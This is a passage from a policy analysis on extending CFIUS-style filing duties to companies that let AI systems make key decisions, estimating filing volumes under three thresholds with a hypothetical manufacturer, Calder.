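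The objection about ordinary automation is harder to answer. Ohio's bill defines AI to include systems that use "rules-based logic", which could cover a program that reorders screws when a bin is nearly empty. If a filing duty used the same definition, almost every manufacturer might have to report its inventory software.

The Tax Justice Network's distinction between fixed instructions and substantial autonomy would exclude the screw program, but it would be less useful for systems that follow fixed rules in some decisions and use their own judgment in others. A better filter may be the importance of the system's decisions, regardless of the type of software. A rule could ignore small contracts until their total passed half of a company's spending, which would exempt the screw program but include Calder, at 60 percent.

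Companies might also avoid a state's rules by incorporating elsewhere, as LoPucki warns, which is a serious weakness of Ohio's bill and Tennessee's law. A federal filing duty would be harder to avoid this way if it applied to businesses operating in the United States, wherever they were formed. Calder could reincorporate in another state in a few days, but it would have much more trouble moving a factory and its military customers.

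### How many companies would have to file

CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025, up from 325 the year before, according to A&O Shearman. A filing requirement that added thousands more could overwhelm it.

The number of new filings would depend on how many companies are in sensitive businesses and how many of them delegate decisions to AI systems. Suppose there are 20,000 such companies. This figure and the percentages in the table are assumptions chosen to show how the threshold affects the number of filings.

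| A company must file if | Assumed share of companies | New filings a year | Compared with 347 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system decides any of the ten matters alone | 10 percent | 2,000 | 5.8 times as many |
| The same, and the company could not operate for 30 days without the system | 1 percent | 200 | 58 percent as many |
| Both of these, and a foreign person can retrain or instruct the system | 0.25 percent | 50 | 14 percent as many |

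Under the broadest threshold, CFIUS would receive 2,347 filings a year. Even if all the new filings were short declarations, CFIUS would request a full notice after 26 percent of them at the 2025 rate, adding 520 notices a year.

The narrowest threshold would bring the total to 397 filings, fewer than the 440 CFIUS received in its busiest year. The middle threshold would bring it to 547, so CFIUS would probably need more staff.

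These results are proportional to the assumptions. If there were 60,000 sensitive companies instead of 20,000, the middle threshold would produce 600 filings. With 20,000 companies, new filings would equal the committee's 2025 caseload if about 1.7 percent of the companies had to file. The share of companies that had to file would probably rise as companies gave AI systems more to do, so a threshold that seemed manageable in its first year might not stay manageable.

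The number of filings also understates the work. The committee's staff know how to read the documents that make up most of a purchase review, but to check a report about an AI system, they might need engineers who could test it. That could be slow, as Oracle's three-year estimate for TikTok's source code suggests. Annual updates would be quicker if little had changed, but if a supplier retrained its system every month, officials would have something new to examine at each update.

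Calder would have to file under the first two thresholds, because its system decides which technicians to dismiss and the company would need six weeks to resume production without it. Under the narrowest threshold, it would file only if the Singapore supplier could change the system. That threshold would cost the least and is the closest to existing law, but it would not cover Calder if nobody directed the system. Officials would need something like the middle threshold to cover that case, along with the staff to handle 200 more filings a year.
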